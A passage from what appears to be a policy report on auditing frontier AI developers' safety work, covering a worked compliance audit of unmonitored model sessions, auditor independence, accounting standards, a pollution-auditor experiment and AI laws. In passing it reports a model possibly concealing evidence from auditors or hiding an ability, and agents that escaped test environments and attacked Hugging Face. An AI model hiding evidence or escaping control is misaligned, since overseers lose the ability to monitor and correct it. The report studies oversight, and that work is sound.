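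Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking its framework. The company called the wording "ambiguous" and argued that it needed the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that this model could not, though it acknowledged having no definitive test. An internal auditor could see when and why OpenAI's staff adopted this interpretation, which the public can't learn by comparing the framework with the safety report.

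Suppose a developer with a similar framework releases a model rated "High" for cybersecurity on 20 March. The audit committee asks whether the company followed the framework before the release. The auditors begin with the version of the framework in force on 20 March and turn each relevant commitment into something they can check, as Homewood and colleagues recommend.

| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
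|---|---|---|
| Staff rate the model's risks before wide use inside the company | The dated rating and the access records | Met: rating on 2 March, wide use from 4 March |
| An automated monitor watches every internal session in which the model acts on its own | Logs of 59 sessions, chosen at random | Not met: 21 sessions have no monitoring record |
| The safety advisory group makes a recommendation before release | Minutes and papers of its meeting | Met: recommendation on 18 March |
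| The board's safety committee approves changes to the framework | Committee minutes and staff messages | Not met: managers narrowed the monitoring rule on 12 March without approval |

The auditors chose a sample of 59 because it gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one unmonitored session if 5% of all sessions were unmonitored:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

The auditors have found far more than one case, so a single forgotten switch cannot be the cause. They choose interviewees from access records and meeting invitations instead of asking managers to suggest people. They see each person alone because, as Homewood and colleagues warn, employees may hold back if they fear retaliation or think that speaking up will change nothing.

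An engineer tells the auditors that everyone on the monitoring team thought the rule covered this model until 12 March, when a manager told the team to stop installing the monitor. The auditors ask for that day's messages and find a note in which the head of research says the rule applies only to models that can work independently for long periods. The test records show that staff did not test for this ability until 14 March. The auditors now have written evidence for the engineer's account and don't need to quote the engineer.

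The auditors rate the finding as high risk. Staff had wide access to the model without the required monitoring in about a third of the sampled sessions, and the head of research narrowed the monitoring rule two days before anyone had the evidence to justify it. If the model had misbehaved in an unmonitored session, the company might not have noticed. The auditors recommend that staff search the surviving records of the unmonitored sessions for misbehaviour. They also recommend that the company either monitor every session or ask the board's committee to approve a narrower rule, with a pass mark for the test.

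The auditors checked compliance with the framework. They do not claim that the model was dangerous or that the monitor would have caught anything. Whether the framework is good enough is a matter for a separate audit.

Management accepts the facts but denies that it broke the rule. It says the rule is ambiguous and promises to clarify the wording by 30 April. The auditors print this reply next to their finding. They add that managers who were unsure what the rule meant should have asked the committee before the release, much as The Midas Project argued in the OpenAI case.

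Boards should look carefully at replies of this kind. In 2024, Anthropic finished some tests three days late. It then clarified its three-month deadline and extended it to six months. The extension may have been sensible, since rushed tests are often worse. But the company changed its rule rather than its conduct, and directors should know which kind of change they are approving.

The chief audit executive presents the report to the audit committee with no other executives in the room. The report begins with the conclusion that the company broke its framework in two respects, followed by management's objection and a list of what the auditors could not check, such as conversations that nobody wrote down. The directors keep the original rule and decide that the board's safety committee must approve any future interpretation that would remove a safeguard.

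In July, after the company's next release, the auditors draw a new sample of 59 sessions. If any session lacks a monitoring record, the finding stays open, even if management says it has fixed the problem. The test is strict because problems of this kind can return. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, five months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

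### Protecting the auditors from management

In the worked audit, the head of research has strong reason to want different auditors next time, so a developer should decide how to protect its auditors before they find any problems.

Auditors who come from the safety teams need a cooling-off period before they audit their former work. The profession's rules require at least 12 months. Gomez and colleagues also want clear cooling-off rules but do not suggest a length. After a year, the tests an engineer used to run may have changed completely, so some of the knowledge the company hired the engineer for may be out of date. During the cooling-off period, the engineer could still audit other areas and explain to colleagues how the tests work, as long as someone else reaches the conclusions about those tests.

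A cooling-off period should also apply to auditors who leave the audit team. Studies of other companies suggest that auditors are more accommodating when they hope to move into management, so a developer could bar them from joining a team for a year after auditing it. This would make the job less attractive, so the company would probably have to pay more to fill it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts of interest for outside auditors, and an in-house team could keep a similar register for the board.

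The board should set the audit budget for several years at a time, with a reserve for specialists and unscheduled reviews. At an AI developer, the budget has to include computing power. If the auditors have to borrow processors from the head of research to repeat a test, the head of research can delay the audit for months without refusing the request. The audit committee should also have to approve the removal of any topic from an audit. At Wells Fargo, an executive removed sales practices from an audit while the bank's audit committee still believed they were included.

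Under the profession's rules, the board only gives its views on the chief audit executive's pay. A developer could go further and let the audit committee set it, mostly in cash and with no bonus tied to releases or the share price. The committee should also hear from the chief audit executive in private before agreeing to a dismissal or transfer, since a transfer can be a less visible way to remove someone.

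These powers protect the auditors only if the directors are free to oppose the chief executive. Anthropic's founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the directors, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Directors elected by the trust could serve on the audit committee and defend an auditor without fearing that the founders would vote them off the board. At a company where the chief executive chooses the directors, the same powers would protect auditors much less, and outside auditors would matter more.

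### Auditors who use the developer's own models

AI could ease the shortage of skilled auditors, as Schuett notes, by reading far more records than a small team can. Anthropic has advertised an audit job in which it wants the person hired to "pioneer" the use of AI to monitor controls and detect risks. An AI developer's auditors would most obviously use the developer's own model, but they may also be auditing that model.

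Auditors can use the company's own model and remain independent, depending on what they ask it to do and whether they can check the result. If the model searches 10,000 messages and points to one in which a manager switched off the monitoring, an auditor can read that message and judge it. If the model reports that it found nothing, or that the safety tests look sound, the auditors have no evidence beyond the model's output.

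The model's statements may be unreliable for several reasons. The model may share the blind spots of the people who trained it. The developer may have trained it, perhaps unintentionally, to assess the company's methods favorably. And a model working against its developer could hide the evidence. Claude's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised a similar concern.

The auditors can measure how much the model misses. Suppose it flags 200 of the 10,000 messages, and the auditors read all 200 and find that 40 matter. They also read 300 messages chosen at random from the 9,800 it did not flag, and find 3 that matter. This suggests that about 98 important messages remain in the unflagged pile:

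3 ÷ 300 × 9,800 = 98

The model would then have found only 40 of about 138, or 29%. The estimate is rough because it depends on just three messages, but it is reason enough for the auditors not to rely on the search. Without the random sample, they might not have realized how much the search missed.

The auditors could also follow METR's advice to Anthropic and use several different models. A rival's model is less likely to be biased towards the developer, but the auditors might have to send secret records to a competitor. They could avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers, though it may be less capable. Models from different companies may still make some of the same mistakes, since they are trained on much of the same text.

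If the auditors use the developer's model, they should choose the version themselves, keep it unchanged throughout the audit, and save every instruction and answer so that someone else can repeat the work. Otherwise the research team could alter the auditors' main tool during an audit of that team. Gomez and colleagues mention the worry that automated audit tools also need auditing, which could lead to an endless series of audits. In practice, the series can end with a person who reads a random sample of the original records and does not report to the head of research.

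## When can outsiders rely on a company's internal findings?

Accounting firms face this question whenever they audit a large company. The company's internal auditors have often already checked many of the records the firm needs to examine. Repeating all of that work would be wasteful, but if the firm relied on it entirely, the company would be vouching for its own accounts.

### How accountants decide

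The main international rules are in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, a standard for external auditors from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It does not require external auditors to use internal auditors' work, and some countries forbid or restrict doing so. Before using the work, external auditors must decide whether the internal auditors' position in the company supports their objectivity, whether the internal auditors are competent, and whether they work systematically, with quality control. If the answer to any of these is no, the external auditors must not use any of the work.

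Internal auditors need both excellent skills and a strong position in the company, because neither can compensate for the lack of the other. The same is true in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality. To judge that position, external auditors look at whether the internal auditors report to the board or can at least reach it directly, whether the board oversees their pay, whether they have other duties, and whether management limits what they may tell outsiders.

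External auditors must still decide how much of the internal auditors' work to use. Under ISA 610, they use less of it when it involves more judgement or when the accounts are more likely to contain a serious error. They make all the significant judgements themselves, repeat some of the internal auditors' tests, and remain solely responsible for their opinion.

Auditors of listed companies in the United States follow a separate standard, AS 2605, from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It also requires them to assess internal auditors' competence and objectivity, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The PCAOB adopted AS 2605 as an interim standard in 2003, and the IIA wants the PCAOB to prioritize replacing it because the internal audit profession has since rewritten its own rules. The IIA has an interest in this because its members'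 work becomes more valuable if external auditors rely on it.

### Applying the rules to a safety team

Suppose an AI developer's safety team tests a new model and concludes that it can't help a novice make a biological weapon. An outside auditor applying ISA 610 to this result would probably find the team competent. But the IAASB treats reporting to management as a significant threat to objectivity, and people with operational duties normally can't count as internal auditors. Both points weaken the case for relying on the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

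The team's tests could still be useful to the outside auditor. Under ISA 610, checks by operational staff count as internal controls, and external auditors test controls to see whether they work. The auditor would therefore ask whether the team's tests would have caught a dangerous model. For example, the auditor could give the team a model trained to hide an ability, without telling them which ability.

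If the developer also had a properly independent internal audit function, the outside auditor could use some of its findings more directly. How far would depend mainly on the judgement behind each one:

| Internal finding | Judgement involved | What an outside auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| The bioweapon filters ran on every channel in March | Very little | Rely on it after repeating a sample of the checks |
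| The model answered 12 of 100 test questions correctly | Some, in marking the answers | Rerun and re-mark a sample |
| The testers got the model to perform as well as it can | A great deal | Try to get better results with other methods |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Nearly all of it is judgement | Form a separate opinion |

Reliance also depends on the level of risk. For the most significant risks, ISA 610 allows external auditors to use only internal audit work that involves little judgement. By that standard, outsiders should rely least on a developer's findings about its most dangerous models, even though the public has the greatest need to trust those findings.

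Repeating a sample of the tests is a good way to expose careless or invented results. But a perfect match would show only that the team had recorded its results correctly, and the tests might still have been too easy.

External auditors can also have a company's internal auditors work under their direction, if the company first promises in writing not to interfere. An outside evaluator who needs an AI developer's employee to run a test on the developer's internal systems could ask for a similar promise.

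### Four levels of outside audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far they can trust an outside audit of an AI developer. The levels rise with the auditors' time and access. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from such audits, but the paper is unusually open about what each level would miss.

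| Level | Time and access | What a favourable report tells the reader | What the auditors can't rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; access to several versions of a model, some private documents | Standard tests revealed no dangerous ability, and there were no glaring gaps in the safeguards | Abilities that only more skilled testing would reveal; practice that differs from the documents; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
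| 2. Moderate | Months; some view of the model's inner workings, internal records, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | The auditors saw all major training runs and releases, and would have noticed most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
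| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware tests and unannounced inspections as well | The auditors would have caught even a determined and well-funded cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels describe how confident the auditors are, not how safe the company is, so a level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 the paper classed METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report as one of the first level 1 audits and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as not yet feasible.

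An audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead readers about the company. The auditors might test a developer's best-known model while its staff use a more capable one with fewer restrictions. The developer might change a filter setting the week after the audit. Two safeguards might work separately but fail together. The public service might be well protected while thieves can reach the servers that store the model weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that audits cover the whole company and that certificates lapse when something important changes.

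The auditors depend heavily on the company's own records and staff, especially at the lower levels. At level 1 they accept most of the company's statements. At level 2 they gather more evidence themselves, including by rerunning some internal tests, but assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Even at level 3 they rely on logs of the company's computing use and have to trust the systems that produce them. Level 4 is meant to remove most of the need for that trust, partly through rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing.

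According to the paper, auditors who are refused access without a good reason should assume the worst about what they couldn't see, as financial auditors may do. This would give companies a reason to grant access, but it works only if the auditors know that the withheld record exists. Internal audit could help by keeping a complete list of the company's models, training runs and safety records, which outside auditors could test by looking for omissions.

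### Reviews of compliance with safety frameworks

Homewood and colleagues propose a narrower review, in which an outsider checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. This makes the reviewer's job easier, but a finding of compliance means very little if the commitment is so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy it. OpenAI's first framework, for example, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative".

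No single kind of firm seems well suited to the work. The four largest accounting firms know how to review compliance and handle secrets, but have little experience with the most advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have that experience, but little in reviewing compliance or handling secrets. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, though this could make it less clear who is responsible for the result.

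They also describe how thorough such a review could be. In the minimal version, an accounting firm looks at documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to delay any release until the result is known. In the most thorough version, subject experts join the accounting firm and examine technical evidence as well, and the company delays some releases until it complies in key areas and publishes a summary. A developer could truthfully describe either as an independent review of its compliance, so the public learns very little from the announcement alone.

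These reviews also start from internal work. Homewood and colleagues list earlier internal reviews as a source of evidence, and suggest that a company complete one before the outsiders arrive so that it can fix problems early. This saves money and probably improves safety. But the outside reviewers might then see the company only after it has fixed those problems, so they should ask for the internal findings as originally written and check when each problem began.

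Staff interviews are valuable because employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. But employees may have legal reasons to keep quiet. A record that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone prove negligence in court, and employees may worry that their confidentiality agreements cover what they tell a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues recommend that managers explain exactly what staff are free to say.

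The reviewers may be too generous in order to keep a large client. The effect is usually hard to measure because nobody knows what an honest reviewer would have reported. Pollution is an exception because someone else can measure the same chimney again.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, working with its environmental regulator. Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each plant chose and paid.

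Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could remove the certification of anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, too little to cover the work at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, which cost about 40,000.

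The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them came under a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant couldn't replace them.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
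- **Checking.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers had the same engineers repeat some of these auditors' readings too, to check their accuracy.

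Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system reduced the share of false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

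Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. For example, a plant could still have bribed a better-paid auditor if nobody checked the audits, and even an auditor whose work was checked would still have wanted a reputation for leniency without random assignment. Some weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonuses helped separately in the second year.

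The auditors in Gujarat were outsiders under both systems, but they reported honestly much more often when the plants could no longer choose or pay them. The experiment may have had a clearer effect than some of the experiments on internal auditors' reporting lines because it changed who controlled the auditors' income and whether anyone checked their work, while those experiments changed who received the report.

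### How AI developers choose their evaluators

In January 2026, developers of advanced AI had much the same power over their evaluators as the plants in Gujarat had over their auditors under the old system. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers decided whether to have an outside evaluation, whom to invite and what the evaluators could see, usually under a confidential contract. Some did not name the evaluators they had used. Philanthropists and the developers themselves funded the work.

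Philanthropic funding solves only part of the problem. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs access to its next model, and may worry that a harsh report will end the relationship. METR takes no money from Anthropic but still gave it a veto over two reviews. In Gujarat, by contrast, the law required the audits, so a plant that refused one risked closure.

Limited access also makes evaluators less likely to detect a flaw. Most could only send requests to a model and read its answers, and they rarely had more than a few weeks, sometimes only days. Some faced low limits on the number of requests, or found that the developer had changed the model halfway through the test. If an evaluator reports no danger after a week of such testing, the result is weak evidence even if the evaluator is honest.

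As the auditing business grows, auditors can come to depend financially on their clients. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting for Enron. Regulators have since restricted accounting firms from consulting for companies they audit, but companies still pay their auditors. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only leading AI developers would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be enough leading developers for every such firm to have that many. Large accounting firms could easily stay below the limit, but they would have to hire or borrow AI experts.

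*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several other ways to pay for audits, such as an industry levy, a regulator-run fund, or payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. It finds too little evidence to recommend one. The Gujarat results support a central fund, provided the developer doesn't choose the auditor and someone checks the work. A fund that pays whichever evaluator the developer picks would still reward leniency.

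Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was for pollution because there are fewer auditors to choose from. In the first year of the pollution experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample. In early 2026, only a handful of organisations specialised in evaluating the most advanced AI, with perhaps a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research had between 15 and 20, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. If only two groups can test a model for some biological risk, and one is excluded because it has just worked for the developer, only one group is left to assign.

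This shortage is a practical reason to use internal auditors' work where accountants would allow it. Suppose a full audit takes 200 days, 120 on tracing records and 80 on questions that need expert judgement. If the developer has an internal audit function that passes the tests in ISA 610, the outsiders could repeat a quarter of its record checks, which would take 30 days, and still spend 80 days on the questions that need judgement. The audit would take 110 days, and the same outside team could cover nearly twice as many developers. At a developer whose only internal checkers are its safety teams, the outsiders would have to do all 200 days of work themselves or leave something out.

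### Should AI auditors need a licence?

In the White House Accord of September 2026, leading developers promised to bring in outside assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and demand for accredited assessors would help it compete with firms that lack accreditation.

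The argument is still reasonable, because a customer or regulator can't easily tell whether an unknown evaluator is competent, and accreditation would at least exclude firms that don't understand AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends accreditation, with separate qualifications for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work under an accredited lead auditor, which matters because there are so few experts.

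But accreditation mostly concerns competence, and it affects auditors' honesty only if they have a real chance of losing their accreditation. The auditors in Gujarat were already certified, had the right degrees and knew how to measure pollution, yet many filed false reports because plants wanted them to and the regulator rarely checked.

*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) similarly propose a permanent board that would keep revising AI audit standards, because fixed ones soon go out of date. They don't trust the industry to write these standards, and warn that internal auditing easily turns into "safety-washing", in which a company uses an audit to look safer than it is. ISA 610 guards against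 a similar problem by requiring external auditors to test internal auditors' work before using it.

The PCAOB's record is a reason not to expect too much of such a body. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who were careless about details or treated the work as box-ticking. Clients also still pay the accounting firms it inspects, so the original incentive remains.

Repeating a random part of each audit, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would be a more direct check. If an evaluator invents 10 results and a second team repeats a random 20% of all results, the second team has about an 89% chance of repeating at least one invented result (1 − 0.8¹⁰). AI is easier to recheck than pollution in one way, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model for the second team to test. The method is less useful for a conclusion such as "the risk is low", because two honest experts may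 disagree about it. A second team could still repeat the tests behind that conclusion and publish its own opinion of the results.

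## What do laws and public commitments require?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main state laws on the most advanced AI, and neither requires developers to have internal auditors examine their safety work. The European Union's Code of Practice and the White House Accord of September 2026 both call for some kind of internal check, but companies sign them voluntarily. The table compares these four with the conditions that two state attorneys general set for OpenAI and the New York Stock Exchange's rule for all listed companies.

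| | Must there be an internal checking team? | Independent of whom? | Who receives the findings? | What can follow a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | An internal audit function "or equivalent" is part of the model arrangement | Not stated for internal auditors | The board or another independent body | A fine, if the company has also broken the AI Act |
| SB 53 (California) | No, the company chooses its own governance practices | Not stated | Directors see whistleblowers' reports; a state office sees summaries of some risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
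| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | No, the company chooses its own governance practices | Not stated | No rule on internal audit findings | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Conditions for OpenAI | No, but there must be a board-level safety committee | The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board | The committee | Court action by an attorney general |
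| White House Accord | Yes | Not stated for the internal team | An independent committee of the board | No penalty in the accord itself |
| New York Stock Exchange | Yes, for risk management in general | Not stated | Management and the audit committee | A public reprimand or delisting |

None of the six says outright that internal checkers must be independent of management, which the auditing profession treats as essential.

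### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it that year, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

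Commitment 8 deals with who is responsible for these risks inside the company. Its Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities and describes a model arrangement for them:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or to another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to the executives who run research and products.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
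- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a chief audit executive, who tells the board whether the company's handling of the risks is adequate.

Ownership, monitoring and assurance correspond to the three lines. The person responsible for assurance is "supported by an internal audit function, or equivalent, and external assurance as appropriate".

This is more explicit than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but although a signatory has to make somebody responsible for internal assurance, it doesn't strictly have to create an audit function. A company that follows the whole model arrangement can presume that it has fulfilled the measure, but one that doesn't may still be able to show that its own arrangement is suitable. Elsewhere the measure mentions internal assurance providers only "if available".

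Much depends on what counts as "equivalent". Anthropic could argue that its Alignment Stress-Testing team qualifies, because the team criticises the company's risk reports and the board receives its comments. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could reply that the team mainly advises the executives who make the decision. The measure also calls for assurance about the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk, which covers more than the quality of a report.

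The Code is stricter about the independence of the risk executive than about that of the auditors. Measure 8.1 does not expressly stop a company from placing its head of internal audit under its head of research. However, under the Code, measures should be interpreted in light of their purpose, and Measure 8.3 lists sufficient independence for risk staff as a sign of a healthy culture. The AI Office could therefore reasonably argue that an audit function under the head of research is not appropriate.

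The rule on risk executives could affect OpenAI, where the vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, has also been in charge of safety since July 2026. OpenAI could not rely on the presumption if it made Glaese the executive responsible for monitoring systemic risks. But it could give that job to someone else, perhaps in legal and compliance, without moving the safety teams.

Measure 8.2 would help auditors more directly because it requires the company's governing bodies to oversee whether people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the company keeps delaying an auditor's requests for processors, the auditor could cite this measure to the board.

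Internal auditors report their findings to the board, and the AI Office does not automatically receive them. It does receive each model's safety report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and show the AI Office evidence of them on request.

The Code gives whistleblowers limited help. Under Measure 8.3, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. Retaliation includes bad performance reviews and a hostile work environment, which matters because internal auditors are more often sidelined than dismissed. But the wording refers to reports to the authorities, so it may not cover an engineer who only tells an internal auditor. The experts who led the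 drafting thought existing legal protections were too limited and asked the AI Office for a dedicated channel that would allow anonymous reports. The AI Office opened one in November 2025.

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, and a company that breaks the Code has not necessarily broken the law. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines for breaking them only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Meta is subject to the same fines even though it did not sign the Code.

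The Commission seems very unlikely to fine a company only because it has no internal auditors. The issue is more likely to come up when a company fails to notice a serious risk and the AI Office asks who was supposed to be checking. A signatory with no good answer would then find it harder to argue that it had followed the Code.

### State laws in California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for ensuring that it follows its own procedures, but the law lets the company choose those practices. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before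 passing the bill.

The law can still turn a voluntary audit into a legal duty, because companies must do what their frameworks say. If a developer's framework says that internal auditors will check the monitoring of its models twice a year, and they check it only once, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that promises only "appropriate governance" would be much harder to sue, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex showed that a lot can depend on one ambiguous sentence.

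SB 53 also requires large developers to give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The people who run the models can also write these assessments, and the law does not require anyone independent to check the summary.

Its rules on whistleblowers are more detailed. A developer may not retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a serious danger or a violation of the law. This protection covers reports to the authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer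 or director of wrongdoing, the company must not share it with that person.

This is the closest thing in SB 53 to an auditor's reporting line to the board, and it could reveal problems that executives would prefer to keep quiet. But it depends on someone deciding to complain. An auditor samples records whether or not anyone is worried, and so can find a filter that has been off for months without anyone noticing.

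The protection also depends on who receives the information. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. SB 53 does not list such organisations among the protected recipients, so it probably would not cover a disclosure to one, though other laws might.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act doesn't require an internal audit function, but the department has long supervised banks and insurers, for which internal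 audit is routine, so its staff may well ask AI developers about it.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law. That law protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It does not require the company to pass such reports to its directors.

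### The conditions for OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, have some authority over charitable assets. In October 2025 both allowed it to reorganise its business as a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Before agreeing, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, secured concessions meant to ensure that the company prioritised safety, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

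The conditions require the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's release decisions, to be part of the foundation's board. The committee can demand safeguards, and can stop a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not be a director of the for-profit company, but may attend that board's meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

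These powers are stronger than those an internal audit function would have, since auditors can't stop a release. But the conditions cover the committee's powers in far more detail than how it gets information. The chair can read what the company's board reads, and that material comes from the executives who want to release the model.

The committee's independence is also incomplete. The ban on serving on both boards applies to the chair, so other committee members may also be directors of the company. They would then oversee safety decisions they had helped make as directors.

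If OpenAI breaks the conditions, either attorney general could go to court. California Attorney General Bonta has already sued OpenAI once, in a case filed on 16 November 2026 against both the foundation and the company. The case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

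The state is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the foundation and one by the company, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count violations in other ways that produce much larger penalties, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more.

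OpenAI replied that the case singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Whatever the court decides, the case gives developers a practical reason to have internal auditors. An auditor can check the logs to see whether staff constantly monitor a test environment before the company publicly claims that they do. However, a critical audit report might later become evidence against the company. A board that acts on such a report would be in a better position than one that ignores it.

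### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Microsoft, whose safety framework mentions independent internal audit, is not among the signatories. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

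1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** The company "empowers" a team to ensure that the controls work as intended and that any problems get fixed.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider carries out independent assessments of whether the controls work as intended.
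4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

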